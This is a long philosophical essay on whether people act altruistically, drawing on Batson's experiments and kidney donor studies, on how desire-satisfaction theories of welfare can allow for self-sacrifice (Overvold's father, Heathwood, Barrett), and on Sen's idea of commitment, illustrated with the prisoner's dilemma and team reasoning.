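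The philosopher Stephen Stich objected in 2007 that a hedonistic motive might be just as reliable as an altruistic one. The hedonistic motive depends on a parent's belief that helping will bring relief, which she could lose if experience seemed to contradict it, but evolution might have built in that belief too firmly for experience to shift it. A parent who never notices her child's trouble also won't act on either motive. Sober and Wilson give a reason to expect people to have altruistic desires, but no evidence that they do.

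Studies of young children provide some evidence of altruism. Felix Warneken and colleagues found that 18-month-olds will cross a room to pick up a clothes peg that an adult has dropped, even if they have to stop playing with a new toy. They help when no parent is there, and rewarding them seems to make them less keen to help later. Children this young probably aren't managing their reputations, but they may want approval, or adults may have rewarded them for helping before. The researchers did not rule out selfish motives as carefully as Batson did.

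### Giving a kidney to a stranger

The helpers in Batson's experiments offered to take mild shocks or spend a few hours with a lonely student. People who give a kidney to a stranger go through months of tests and then major surgery. The risk of death is small (about one in 10,000 in recent American figures), so this is still a much smaller sacrifice than the soldier's. But a donor usually doesn't know the recipient, can withdraw at any time, and could have avoided distress about kidney patients by not thinking about them.

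Abigail Marsh, a psychologist at Georgetown University, has studied such donors for more than a decade. In 2014 she and her colleagues compared 19 of them with 20 people who had not donated. On average the donors had a larger right amygdala, a part of the brain involved in responding to fear, and it reacted more strongly when they saw frightened faces. In 2018 her group studied 25 donors and 27 other people as they felt pain and as they watched a stranger feel it. In the anterior insula, a region active during pain, the donors responded more similarly to their own pain and the stranger's than the other people did.

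These findings suggest that donors are unusually sensitive to other people's fear and pain. A hedonist could take this as support, since people who feel others' suffering so strongly have more distress of their own to relieve. The scans show what donors feel when they see suffering, but not whether they help in order to stop feeling it.

Marsh's group has also studied donors' relationships. Most people are less generous to strangers than to those close to them, and many expect someone who treats everyone alike to be a worse friend. *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality* (Amormino, Kagel and colleagues) covered 59 kidney donors and a close friend or relative of each. The friends and relatives did not report poorer relationships, and they were similarly altruistic. This makes it less likely that donors help strangers to get affection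 they lack from friends and family.

Emma Massey and colleagues followed up a small group in the Netherlands who had given a kidney to a stranger, and reported in 2010 that the donors had little regret and often felt that donating had been good for them. In Britain, Hannah Maple and colleagues found in 2014 that people who gave to strangers did about as well psychologically as people who gave to someone they knew. Hospitals screen out candidates who seem likely to cope badly, so these results don't show how an average person would feel after donating.

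Like Heathwood's guilt-prone donor, someone who ends up happier for having given a kidney made no sacrifice on balance, but she didn't necessarily give it in order to be happier. As Butler would say, she may be pleased because a stranger is well. Happiness may also come before the donation. In another 2014 paper, Kristin Brethel-Haurwitz and Marsh found that American states whose residents reported higher well-being had more of these donors per person, although a comparison between states doesn't show whether the donors themselves were happier.

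### What a hedonist can still say

Even with Batson's sealed envelopes, the Stanford entry points out, participants who believed in an all-knowing God might have helped to avoid divine punishment, especially if they thought God cared most about the people for whom they felt empathy. *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* (Doris, Stich and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Batson studied religious people's helping, the results for one common type of religious outlook were consistent with altruism but did not exclude other explanations. Kidney donors offer some indirect evidence. Amormino's "Beliefs about humanity, not higher power, predict extraordinary altruism", described in PsyPost's *New psychology research provides insight into the nature of extraordinary altruism* (2022), found that donors were less cynical about other people than similar non-donors were. The finding stated in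 its title suggests that fear of God isn't what distinguishes donors as a group, though it could still motivate some of them.

A hedonist may also be right about many individual acts. Most of the low-empathy students in the Elaine experiment left when they could, as people seeking relief would. Some soldiers may well die to escape shame. But psychological hedonism is a claim about every action, so a single person who helps for someone else's sake would refute it. Batson's experiments make it likely that such people exist. To defend the theory, a hedonist would need to name the reward these people were after and show that they stop helping when they can get it more easily another way.

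Hedonists have a better case on the origins of altruism. Children may come to care about others partly because adults praise them for it, much as Rigoli's Alexander settles on conquest because it tends to bring rewards. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz would still call such a desire altruistic, in a sense they call non-classical, because it is a desire for the other person's good. Some helping may not involve an ultimate desire. Gęsiarz and Crockett suggest that people sometimes help out of habit, or from an innate disposition that was useful to their ancestors.

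Ruling out every selfish explanation wouldn't show that people help out of concern for the person in need. Someone may give a kidney because she thinks fairness requires it, or take her turn on a dangerous patrol because those are the rules, without feeling much for anyone who benefits. Batson called the first motive, upholding a moral principle, "principlism". In 2011 he wrote that he knew of no clear evidence either way on whether it is ever an ultimate goal.

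## A father who dies for his sons' education: whether satisfied preferences capture the loss

If people sometimes act purely for someone else's sake, a theory of welfare should allow that they can end up worse off for it. Theories that define welfare by preferences seem to rule this out, because a person who knowingly makes a sacrifice is doing what she prefers. Overvold illustrated the problem in 1980 with a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive private college. He isn't rich, and his only real asset is a large life insurance policy. After considering his options carefully, he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. All four sons later finish their education and live very happily.

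Heathwood also describes what would have happened if the father had decided against dying. He would have tried and failed to pay for college, and his sons would have had decent but less happy lives. He would have felt guilty from time to time, learned to get over it, and lived a long and mostly satisfying life. He knows all this when he chooses. It seems obvious that he gave up a good life for his sons.

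### Overvold's argument

Overvold criticised a theory that ranks whole lives by the preferences of the person living them. In its simplest form, which Heathwood calls life preferentism, one life is better for someone than another if and only if she prefers it. This gives the wrong answer when she is mistaken about the facts. For example, a traveller who is mistaken about the length of a layover may prefer the flight that is worse for her. The philosopher Richard Brandt, as Overvold read him, therefore counted only the preferences a person would have with all the available information vividly in mind.

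The father already has the information, so even this version implies that dying was the best thing for him. Overvold argued that the same thing happens in every case:

1. An act is a self-sacrifice only if it is voluntary, informed and worse for the agent than some alternative.
2. If an act is voluntary, it is the one the agent most wants to perform.
3. If it is also informed, she prefers the life it leads to with all the relevant facts in mind.
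4. The life a person prefers with all the relevant facts in mind is the best one for her.
5. So a voluntary, informed act is never worse for the agent than an alternative, and self-sacrifice is impossible.

Step 4 is the theory itself. Brandt came to agree with Overvold and wrote in 1982 that he must have some desires whose satisfaction does not add to his welfare. Sen had already complained in 1977 that preference theories make people egoists by definition.

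Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, finds four assumptions behind the argument:

- Every desire counts towards welfare.
- Only desires motivate altruistic acts.
- It is always best for a person to satisfy her present desires as fully as possible.
- Desires motivate in proportion to their strength.

Giving up any one of these claims could make room for self-sacrifice. Some philosophers give up the claim that only desires motivate. Perhaps the father had no desire to die and acted because he believed he ought to, in which case his death may not have satisfied a desire. But a theory of welfare that relied on this would fail if moral beliefs can't move people by themselves. It also wouldn't cover people who sacrifice themselves against their moral beliefs. As Mariqueo-Russell points out, someone might give her life to save a person she loves while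 knowing that he will go on to do great harm.

### Adding up satisfied desires

Heathwood instead gives up the assumption about present desires, and with it step 4. He thinks we should compare the lives by looking at everything the father would want in the course of each and how much of it he would get, rather than by asking him which life he prefers. According to desire satisfactionism, one life is better for a person than another if and only if it contains a greater balance of satisfied over frustrated desires, with stronger desires counting for more. A desire counts as satisfied if what the person wants comes about, whether or not the person feels satisfied.

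Suppose, using invented numbers, that the father's desire for his sons to go to college has a strength of 60 and his desire to go on living has a strength of 10. If he lives, he has another 30 years, in which the satisfaction of his other desires exceeds their frustration by 7 points a year. The years before his decision are the same either way.

| | Short life | Long life |
|---|---|---|
| Sons go to college | +60 | −60 |
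| He goes on living | −10 | +10 |
| Spells of guilt | 0 | −30 |
| Other desires over 30 years | 0 | +210 |
| Total | +50 | +130 |

When he chooses, he prefers the short life because his desires favour it by 60 to 10. But the long life is better for him by 80 points, most of which would come from desires he doesn't yet have. He can therefore choose voluntarily, know all the facts, and still do what is worse for himself.

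There are other reasons to add up desires in this way. Someone who most wants to go cycling, not knowing that it will rain, is better off at home, because once she is wet she will badly want to be somewhere else. Desire satisfactionism gives this answer without appealing to what she would want if she knew the forecast. A person's preferences about her life as a whole also change with age. If the best life is the one she prefers, the same life could be good for her by her preferences at 20 and bad for her by those at 60. Heathwood thinks this makes no more sense than asking how long her life was relative to a certain date.

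But the father's loss depends on how strong his desires are. If his desire to send his sons to college had a strength of 150, the short life would score 140 and the long life only 40, so the theory would imply that dying is better for him. The more he cares about his sons' education, the less he loses, according to the theory, by dying for it. This is hard to believe, since he gives up the same 30 years however much he cares.

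### Desires that come true after death

The result is less strange if we leave out desires that are satisfied only after a person's death. The father is dead when his first son starts college, so the short life scores −10 however much he wanted his sons to be educated. Dying is then best for him only if that desire is stronger than 200, in which case his remaining years would contain more frustration than satisfaction.

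Overvold thought it hard to see how anything that happens after a person's death could serve her interests. Heathwood's narrower theory, which counts a desire only if the person believes she has what she wants, implies that the father gains nothing from what happens after he dies. But it also implies that an affair doesn't harm a husband who never finds out about it and whose life it doesn't otherwise affect. Heathwood notes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that some people find this unacceptable.

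Other philosophers do count desires that come true after the person no longer has them. Dale Dorsey has suggested that the person benefits at the time of the desire, so what the sons did later would have made the father better off while he was alive. The kind of desire may also matter. Someone who has wanted for years to go skydiving on her fortieth birthday, but dreads it when the day comes, gains nothing by going, perhaps because she only ever wanted to go if she still felt like it. The father, however, wants his sons to go to college whether or not he is alive to want it.

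People carry out the wishes of the dead, but they may do so out of respect or because they promised. Leaving those wishes out of account gives a more believable answer in the father's case, but anyone who thinks an undiscovered affair harms the husband needs another reason for excluding them.

### The Samaritan and the soup kitchen

A defender of Overvold's argument could object that a fully informed father would not prefer the short life if the long one satisfied more of his desires, because nothing would attract him to a life that he knows contains less of what he wants.

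Heathwood replies that people often know what they will want later and still don't act on it. Someone can be quite certain that she will wish she had gone to the dentist and still prefer not to go. She may be weak-willed, but the same thing can happen to people who aren't. He imagines an evil genius who offers a good Samaritan two lives:

- a life of decadence, which she will enjoy wanting, while everyone else is miserable and she has no wish that they weren't;
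- a life of toil, which she will want to escape, while everyone else flourishes and she has no desire that they should.

The Samaritan can see that a life of decadence would satisfy far more of her desires, but she is too benevolent to choose it. She can't be hoping to enjoy other people's happiness, because if she chooses toil she will no longer care about their happiness.

The father and the Samaritan both give up things they would want in the future. Heathwood also considers a case where nothing in the future is at stake. Alice badly wants to go to a disco with her friends on Friday night, but decides that volunteering at a soup kitchen would be right, and stays there all evening. Since she is free to leave, it seems she must want to be at the soup kitchen more than at the disco. It then seems that she gets more desire satisfaction at the soup kitchen, and so makes no sacrifice.

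Heathwood finds a fallacy in this last step. The step measures how good the disco would have been for Alice by the desires she has at the soup kitchen, when the relevant desires are the ones she would have had at the disco. Suppose that at the soup kitchen her desire to be there has a strength of 6 and her desire to be at the disco a strength of 4, for a balance of 2. At the disco, her desire to be there might have risen to 7 and her desire to be at the soup kitchen fallen to 2. She would also have wanted to hear the song that was playing and to dance with the person she was dancing with, which might have added 4. The balance would then have been 7 + 4 − 2 = 9, so she gave up 7 points even though she preferred to be at the soup kitchen all evening.

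If Alice would instead have spent the whole time at the disco wishing she were at the soup kitchen, desire satisfactionism would imply that she made no sacrifice. That would no longer seem wrong, because she would have had a bad night there.

A smaller case is harder for the theory. In Heathwood (2019), *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, two friends both crave the last slice of pizza, and one claims to be full so that the other will take it. She craves the slice all evening but never wishes she had chosen differently, because she thinks she did the right and selfless thing. She did what she most wanted to do, never stopped preferring that choice, and lost no later satisfactions. Eating the slice would have given her some new satisfactions, as the disco would have given Alice, but Heathwood accepts that the simple theory has trouble here. It seems to imply that going without was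 best for her, when in fact she did her friend a small favour at her own expense.

### Which desires count

Robert Adams pointed out that what he called idealistic desires cause the same trouble as altruistic ones. Someone who loves truthfulness may refuse to lie, and someone who cares about human dignity may refuse to grovel, even when refusing leaves her much worse off and helps nobody. A preference theorist could avoid the problem by not counting idealistic desires, but then she has to say which desires they are.

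Overvold proposed counting only desires about oneself. More exactly, a desire counts only if what the person wants cannot be the case at a given time unless she exists at that time. The father's sons can go to college without him, so his desire for them to go does not count, and under this proposal his death is a loss.

This restriction excludes some desires whose satisfaction is good for a person. If someone's dearest wish tonight is that her team wins, and it does, the night went well for her in at least that respect, even though the team could have won if she had not existed. The restriction also includes desires that can be satisfied at great personal sacrifice. *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* (Barrett, 2025) attributes this objection to David Velleman, who pointed out that doing one's duty can require such a sacrifice, and that nobody can do her duty without existing. So if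 the father wanted most to do his duty to his sons, that desire counts, and the theory again fails to recognize his death as a sacrifice. Adams's truth-teller raises the same difficulty, since she wants not to lie herself.

In the 2019 paper, Heathwood distinguishes two senses of "want". In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get. In the other sense, she wants only what attracts her and what she feels some enthusiasm for. Justin Gosling gave an example in which he is longing for a country walk when a note arrives from a depressed acquaintance who relies on his company. He goes to see the man with a sinking heart. He wants to go in the behavioural sense, since he chooses to, but only the walk appeals to him.

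Heathwood proposes that only attraction counts towards welfare. The person who gave up the pizza was more attracted to eating it than to her friend's having it, so she lost out. But idealists can sometimes benefit from getting what they want. Someone who would love to see her friend enjoy the slice, and would feel guilty eating it herself, may be better off without it.

The distinction also helps answer Derek Parfit's objection to adding up satisfied desires. Suppose someone injects you with an addictive drug that has no pleasant or unpleasant effects. Every morning you wake up with a very strong desire for more, and there is always enough. If each satisfied desire is worth 5 points, the addiction is worth 1,825 points a year, yet few people would want it. Parfit suggested looking at people's preferences about their lives as a whole, or large parts of them, but that brings back the problem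 of the father. Heathwood answers that such an addict is disposed to take the drug without finding it attractive, so satisfying the desire does him no good.

Mariqueo-Russell doubts that these are two kinds of desire, because the same desire can lose its appeal and regain it. He also thinks that a mildly depressed person who feels little enthusiasm for anything can still benefit from getting what she wants. And a parent may be enthusiastic about sacrificing herself to save her children from terrible harm, so counting only desires for what appeals to her doesn't explain why her act is a sacrifice. This last objection is weaker if she dies, because Heathwood can still count the later satisfactions she misses. It is stronger if she survives and loses little that she would later have wanted, though Heathwood would accept that she may then have done what was best for herself.

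Mariqueo-Russell's own solution is to deny that desires always motivate in proportion to their strength. He gives the example of spending a sunny day handing out leaflets about air pollution. The work is important but dull, and a volunteer may feel all day that she would rather be in the park. Suppose her desire to be in the park has a strength of 8 and her desire to hand out leaflets has a strength of 5, but the weaker desire motivates her more. By handing out leaflets, she satisfies 5 and frustrates 8, for a balance of −3. She therefore makes a sacrifice that day, even if she gives up nothing later.

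There is some independent evidence that the strength of a desire can differ from how much it motivates. Mariqueo-Russell cites a severely depressed man who had electroshock therapy, despite always having hated the idea, in the hope of being well enough for his son's wedding. When the day came he couldn't get out of bed, and he said it broke his heart. It would be odd to conclude that he didn't want to go. This shows that a strong desire can fail to move someone, but not that a weak one can move someone more than it should. The proposal also can't explain Overvold's case by itself, because the father wants his sons to go to college more than anything. Mariqueo-Russell accepts Heathwood's explanation of the father's case and offers his own for people like the volunteer.

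Barrett keeps the assumption that people do what they most want, and asks for whose sake they want it. A father may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own. In both cases the same person wants the same thing, and he may want it equally strongly. Barrett concludes that a desire has four parts: the person who has it, what she wants, how strongly she wants it, and for whose sake. He proposes that something is good for a person to the extent that she wants it for her own sake.

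Overvold's father presumably wants his sons to get an education mainly for their sake. If 50 of the 60 points are for them and 10 are for him, only the 10 count towards his welfare. Counting only what people want for their own sake also explains why parents can benefit when their children do well. A mother who tells her son, "Even if you don't care about your own safety, wear a helmet for me," wants him to be safe partly for her own sake.

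This may look circular. If wanting something for my own sake just means wanting it because it is good for me, then Barrett has explained what is good for me in terms of itself. He replies that we can want something for a person's sake without wanting it because it is good for that person. A parent might tell a grown-up child who is thriving on a life of villainy that she wants him to be a good person for his sake, even if it makes him worse off.

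This reply raises a problem for Barrett's own theory. If a parent can want this for her child, the child can surely want it for himself. Suppose Adams's truth-teller says that she wants to be honest for her own sake, even though it will make her worse off. Barrett's theory implies that honesty benefits her, and if this is her strongest desire for herself, it may imply that she is not worse off. Barrett accepts that becoming morally upright benefits someone who wants it for her own sake. That is plausible if she gives up little, but less so if being honest means losing everything else she cares about. His proposal works better for people who make sacrifices for others than for those who make them for an ideal of how they themselves should live.

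### Whether martyrdom is good for the martyr

A martyr may care more about her cause than about anything else, so a theory that gives special weight to people's deepest values might seem to make her death good for her. Raibley (2013) starts from such a theory in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*. He distinguishes values from mere desires, such as a sudden urge to knock down an icicle. A person values something if she cares about it steadily and for its own sake, sees caring about it as part of who she is, and treats it as a reason to act. On this theory, she benefits from realising her values knowingly and through her own efforts, and she benefits more when the value is more important to her.

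Raibley describes a 29-year-old dissident from her country's privileged class who values democratic reform above everything else. She can best achieve it by protesting publicly at a critical moment, and she knows that the state will execute her for it. She protests, and the state executes her.

If she achieves the reform, the theory implies that this is good for her to some degree. But it is best for her to realise her values as fully as she can over her whole life, and she would probably realise far more of them by living a normal lifespan. Her death is therefore still likely to be bad for her on balance. If the reform comes after her death, she may not benefit from it at all, since she has to know that she has achieved it. If she also values speaking out, she does achieve that before she dies, but she would probably achieve many more things in the decades she loses.

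Raibley is less sure about the case where the penalty is prison and she would stop caring about almost anything if she failed to protest. Protesting might realise her values more than any alternative. He suggests that it may not be a sacrifice then, because nothing else she could do would be as true to herself. He also suggests that an act can be best for someone and still be a self-sacrifice if it costs her basic goods such as health and happiness. The second suggestion doesn't address Overvold's argument, which was about acts that leave the agent worse off than she could have been. A patient who loses a leg to save her life suffers a harm, but she isn't sacrificing herself.

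Later in the paper, Raibley revises the theory, partly because of cases like that of Claudia, an attorney invented by Daniel Haybron. She has the wealth and status she values most, but she is anxious, short-tempered and mildly depressed. The original theory implies that her life is going rather well. On the revised theory, people's lives go well to the extent that they function well as agents. They must be realising their values and have the health, happiness and habits of mind to keep doing so. Their values should also fit together and respond to experience, and the length of their lives counts too.

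This theory makes it easier to say what the executed dissident lost. Dying at 29 is bad for her even if she cared little about living to old age. Her protest may be good for her in one way, and could even be better for her than a life in which nothing mattered to her any more, but that doesn't make her short life good overall. The drawback is that what she wants or values no longer determines how well her life goes.

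### What preferences can say about welfare

A preference theorist can say both that the father valued his sons' education above his own life and that he lost a great deal by dying for it, but the two claims depend on different facts. His ranking when he made the choice is evidence of what he valued, while his loss depends on what he would have wanted and got if he had lived.

So we can't work out what was good for him from his choice alone. Some economists have assumed that we can. In a textbook on welfare economics, D. M. Winch counted a person as better off if he is in a position he has chosen, which implies that the father was better off dead. Heathwood thinks economists like such definitions partly because choices are easier to measure than attraction. The sums Heathwood recommends would be difficult to do. We would have to estimate desires the father never lived to have, and compare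 the strength of a desire he had at 40 with one he would have had at 70. We can use gambles of the kind von Neumann and Morgenstern used to compare his desires at one time, but they don't show how to compare desires 30 years apart.

Even with perfect information, a theory based only on desires can't describe every loss. If someone has to give up what he wants and then learns to want only what he has, all his desires are satisfied, although he may seem badly off. Ian Tully has raised a similar problem about severe depression, which sometimes removes desires altogether. Mariqueo-Russell answers that depression usually frustrates many desires without removing them, as it did for the man who missed his son's wedding. That is a good answer for that man's case, but it doesn't cover someone who no longer wants anything.

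Suppose Overvold's father would have come to want almost nothing soon after deciding to live. Desire satisfactionism then implies that he gave up almost nothing by dying, because he would have had few desires left to satisfy. Anyone who thinks he still lost something, such as the company of his sons, has to say that it would have been good for him whether or not he wanted it.

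## Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma: how commitment differs from preference

The father in Overvold's example loved his sons, so it is easy to say what he wanted when he died for them. It is harder to say what people want when they give something up for a group whose other members they hardly know, since they may say only that they were doing their share. Much of the debate about such people has centred on a game called the prisoner's dilemma, in which the sacrifice is small and the payoffs are clear.

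The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story in which police question two suspects separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep silent than if both confess. The farmer with the irrigation channel can face the same problem. Suppose she shares the channel with one neighbour, neither can see how much the other takes, and both are selling their land after this harvest. Each can take a fair share of the water or take extra. The table gives their profits in thousands of dollars, hers first.

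| | He takes his share | He takes extra |
|---|---|---|
| She takes her share | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| She takes extra | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If she cares only about her own profit, she should take extra. This earns her 3 instead of 2 if he takes his share, and 1 instead of 0 if he takes extra. The same reasoning applies to him, so they both take extra and earn 1 each, although they could have earned 2 each.

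In *Theories of Team Agency*, Gold and Sugden (2007) define the game by the order of its payoffs. Each player does best by defecting (here, taking extra) while the other cooperates, second best when both cooperate, third best when both defect, and worst by cooperating alone. Gold and Sugden also require that mutual cooperation be better for each player than an equal chance of being the cheat or the victim. That holds here, since mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and the equal chance gives an average of (3 + 0) ÷ 2 = 1.5.

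A theory that assumes players want only money predicts that nobody will cooperate. Yet 40% to 50% of people typically do in experiments where they play once, anonymously and for money, according to a 1995 review by David Sally that Gold and Sugden cite. Some of them may have misunderstood the game, but it's unlikely that nearly half did.

Concern for the other player could explain cooperation. Suppose the farmer values each dollar her neighbour earns at a fraction w of a dollar of her own. If he takes his share, taking only her share is worth 2 + 2w to her, and taking extra is worth 3. If he takes extra, the values are 3w and 1 + w. In both cases she should take only her share if w is more than one half. A farmer who cares this much about her neighbour is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because the outcome that earns her most isn't the one she likes best.

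### Torture and two apples

Amartya Sen thinks that some people cooperate without caring this much about the other player. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he distinguishes sympathy, in which another person's situation affects your own welfare, from commitment. If knowing that a government tortures people makes you sick, you feel sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you have a commitment.

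Sen first defined a committed act as one that the agent expects to leave her with less welfare than another act she could choose. This is close to Overvold's definition of self-sacrifice. But someone who campaigns against torture may happen to enjoy the work, so Sen widened the definition to include acts that are best for the agent, provided she would have done them even if they weren't.

He also called action from sympathy "in an important sense egoistic", because a sympathetic person is pleased by other people's pleasure and pained by their pain. Butler's argument and the Elaine experiments suggest that this conclusion does not follow. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, gives a more careful reading, in which sympathy can be a feeling without action, as when someone is glad to hear that a friend has recovered. When a sympathetic person does act, she may expect to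 feel better without that being her goal. Peacock concludes that sympathy and commitment differ in the person's reason for acting, not in how much welfare she expects.

Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. Boy A tells boy B to choose, and B takes the large one. A complains that this is unfair. B asks which apple A would have taken, and A says the small one. B replies that A then has nothing to complain about, because he got the small one.

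If A would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, B would be right, because A would have the same apple and the same pleasure in seeing B enjoy the large one. Sen infers from A's anger that A would have taken the small apple out of commitment, and that he wanted the large one all along. *Sen's Apples* describes this kind of commitment as following a social norm at one's own expense. But the economist Geoffrey Brennan doubts that the story is about commitment, as Peacock notes in a chapter on norms. One reason for doubt is that A may only want to look polite. He would have got credit for good manners by choosing the small apple, but he gets none for being left with it.

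### When every choice counts as self-interest

Sen challenged an old assumption. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth wrote that the first principle of economics was that every agent acts only from self-interest, although he thought real people were mostly "impure" egoists. Sen pointed out that many motives lie between caring only about oneself and caring equally about everyone, since people also act for their families, friends, neighbourhoods and social classes.

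Some later economists protected the principle by changing its meaning. In the theory of revealed preference, the farmer maximises her utility whether she takes her share or takes extra. If utility also measures her interests, she acts in her own interest either way. Sen calls this "definitional egoism". A person who chooses consistently will seem to be maximising her own utility even if she is, in his words, "a raving altruist or a class conscious militant". But a number derived from her choices doesn't measure how well off she is, even if economists define it that way.

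Sen grants that the theory of revealed preference has some content, because it rules out inconsistent choices. If the farmer takes only her share one day and more the next, in the same situation, no single ranking fits both choices. But the theorist can always say that her tastes have changed, or that she likes variety. By 1977, researchers had made few systematic attempts to check whether people's everyday choices were consistent. Sen thought a poll would find some economists who believed the theory couldn't be refuted, some who believed it could be but hadn't been, and some who believed it was obviously false.

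His remedy is to use evidence besides choices, such as what people say about their welfare and their reasons. The surveys of job and college choices used such evidence and found a gap between choice and expected happiness that revealed preference cannot record.

### Rankings of rankings

Sen argued that economists expect too much of a single preference ranking. They use it to represent what a person chooses, what is in her interest and what she thinks she should do, as if these were always the same. He called someone who needs only one ranking for all these purposes a "rational fool".

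He proposed that a person can have several rankings of the same outcomes and can also rank those rankings. A ranking of rankings is called a meta-ranking. The farmers' dilemma has four outcomes, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to rank them without ties. A meta-ranking could order all 24, but it only needs to order the few that matter.

Sen had already compared three of them in a 1974 essay, *Choice, Orderings and Morality*. Applied to the farmer, they are:

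| Ranking | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Only she takes extra | Both take their share | Both take extra | Only he takes extra |
| Assurance | Both take their share | Only she takes extra | Both take extra | Only he takes extra |
| Other-regarding | Both take their share | Only he takes extra | Only she takes extra | Both take extra |

If she acts on the profit ranking, she takes extra whatever he does. On the other-regarding ranking, she takes her share whatever he does. On the assurance ranking, she does what she expects him to do. How confident she must be that he will take his share before she takes hers depends on the strength of her preferences. Suppose the four outcomes in the assurance ranking are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 to her, and she thinks he will take his share with probability q. Taking her share is then worth 3q, and taking extra is worth 2q +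 (1 − q), or 1 + q. So she should take her share if q is more than one half.

Sen's moral meta-ranking puts the other-regarding ranking first, the assurance ranking second and the profit ranking last. If both farmers act on the other-regarding ranking, or on the assurance ranking while trusting each other, they earn 2 each instead of the 1 each they would earn by acting on the profit ranking. So both do better, even by the profit ranking, when neither acts on it.

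This formalizes the idea of a meta-goal. The farmer still likes money, and the profit ranking still correctly describes her financial interests. But she wants the channel to keep working, even under new owners, and this goal determines which ranking she acts on. Sen's format also fits a smoker who wishes she didn't enjoy smoking so much. Cigarettes rank high in her present preferences, but she would rather have preferences in which they ranked lower.

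The smoker also shows a limitation of the idea, because she can wish this and still light another cigarette. A meta-ranking describes which preferences a person thinks she should act on, but it doesn't explain why she sometimes acts on them and sometimes doesn't. It also doesn't protect her from people who don't cooperate. If the farmer acts on the other-regarding ranking and her neighbour acts on the profit ranking, he earns 3 and she earns nothing. David Gauthier argues that people who keep agreements can avoid this outcome by recognising one another and cooperating only among themselves.

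### Acting on someone else's goals

In *Goals, Commitment, and Identity* (1985), Sen went further. He separated three assumptions that economists tend to make together:

- A person's welfare depends only on what she herself consumes and experiences, and not on how others are doing.
- Her only goal is to maximise her own welfare.
- She bases every choice entirely on her own goals.

Sympathy is an exception to the first assumption, and Overvold's father is an exception to the second. Sen thinks that committed people are exceptions to the third, although it seems to allow none. In *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, Sen (2005) credits Gary Becker and other economists with broadening the idea of self-interest, but says that a person can also follow rules that go beyond pursuing her own goals, even unselfish ones.

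In one of Sen's examples, from *The Idea of Justice* (2009), an airline passenger is enjoying the sun in a window seat. The man beside her asks her to lower the shade so that he can see his screen and play a computer game. She thinks the game is silly and that he would be better off reading the news, but she lowers the shade. Sen thinks she has let the man pursue his goal without making it her own.

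In *Construing Sen on Commitment*, Philip Pettit finds it hard to understand how people could put their own goals "offline" and act purely out of commitment to others. On the usual view, someone who acts on purpose wants something and believes the action will help bring it about. If the passenger lowers the shade on purpose, she must want something, such as to be courteous or to let the man see his screen, and whatever she wants is then one of her goals.

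Pettit suggests that Sen was counting only a person's long-standing goals, which fit together in a system. Lowering a shade for a stranger may not serve any of these goals, but the passenger can form a new one when he asks her, perhaps just for the flight.

Pettit is probably right that she has some goal, but it doesn't seem to be the same as the man's. If she wanted him to play his game, she would have a reason to lend him her charger when his battery ran out, and she may not want to. She seems instead to accept a limit on how far she will pursue her own comfort at his expense. *Identity Commitment and Morality* (2016) also defends Sen against the objection that his view would require us to adopt other people's goals, and argues that we can accept his view of rationality and still explain actions by beliefs and desires. If so, Sen and Pettit disagree less than they appear to.

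Daniel Hausman defends the preference account in another way. As Peter and Schmid explain, he reserves "preference" for a person's ranking after she has taken everything into account, including her commitments. If the farmer has promised to take only her share, she may rank keeping her promise and earning 2 above breaking it and earning 3. She then acts on her preferences when she keeps her promise, but not necessarily in her own interest.

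This is a good reply to the charge of definitional egoism, because Hausman's rankings don't measure welfare. But two farmers might have the same ranking, one because she cares about her neighbour's income and the other because she gave her word. If the neighbour's income no longer depended on how much water they took, the first farmer would have no reason to hold back, but the second would still have a promise to keep. We could not predict this difference from the ranking they share. Hausman can explain it by the farmers' reasons for their rankings, but that explanation relies on commitment.

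### "What should we do?"

So far each farmer has asked what she should do, given what the other might do. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold have developed theories of team reasoning, in which each player asks what "we" should do. She works out which combination of actions would be best for the group and does her part.

Gold and Sugden write this out as an argument that any member of a group could use:

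1. I am a member of this group.
2. Each of us identifies with the group, which means thinking of it as a single agent with a single objective.
3. Each of us wants the group's payoff to be as high as possible.
4. One combination of actions gives the group a higher payoff than any other.
5. So I should do my part in that combination.

Premises 2 to 4 must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they are true, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

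Suppose the two farmers take their average profit as the group's payoff. This is 2 if both take their share, 1.5 if one takes extra, and 1 if both take extra. The best combination is for both to take their share, so each should do so. If a farmer earned 5 instead of 3 by being the only one to take extra, the average in that case would be 2.5. The two combinations in which only one farmer takes extra would then be equally good and better than the others, so neither farmer could use this argument to decide what to do.

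In the original dilemma, an altruist who cares as much about her neighbour's income as her own would also take only her share. But team reasoning is different from caring about others, as a second game, called Hi-Lo, shows. Two players each choose High or Low without communicating. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing otherwise.

Individual reasoning doesn't lead the players to choose High, even though it seems obvious that they should. If p is the probability that the other player will choose High, then High is worth 2p and Low is worth 1 − p, so High is better only if p is more than one third. A player can't work out p just from knowing that the other player is rational, because he is trying to predict her in the same way. Altruism doesn't help either, because if each player adds the other's payoff to her own, the payoffs double to 4 and 2, and High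 is still better only if p is more than one third. A team reasoner can note that High is best for both of them and do her part by choosing it.

In experiments the overwhelming majority choose High, but this doesn't prove that they use team reasoning. A player who thinks the other might choose at random would put p at one half, which makes High the better choice. Gold and Sugden think imperfect rationality is an unsatisfactory explanation when the right choice is so obvious. Their objection is reasonable for a theory of how people should reason, but in practice people may well choose High by roughly guessing what the other will do.

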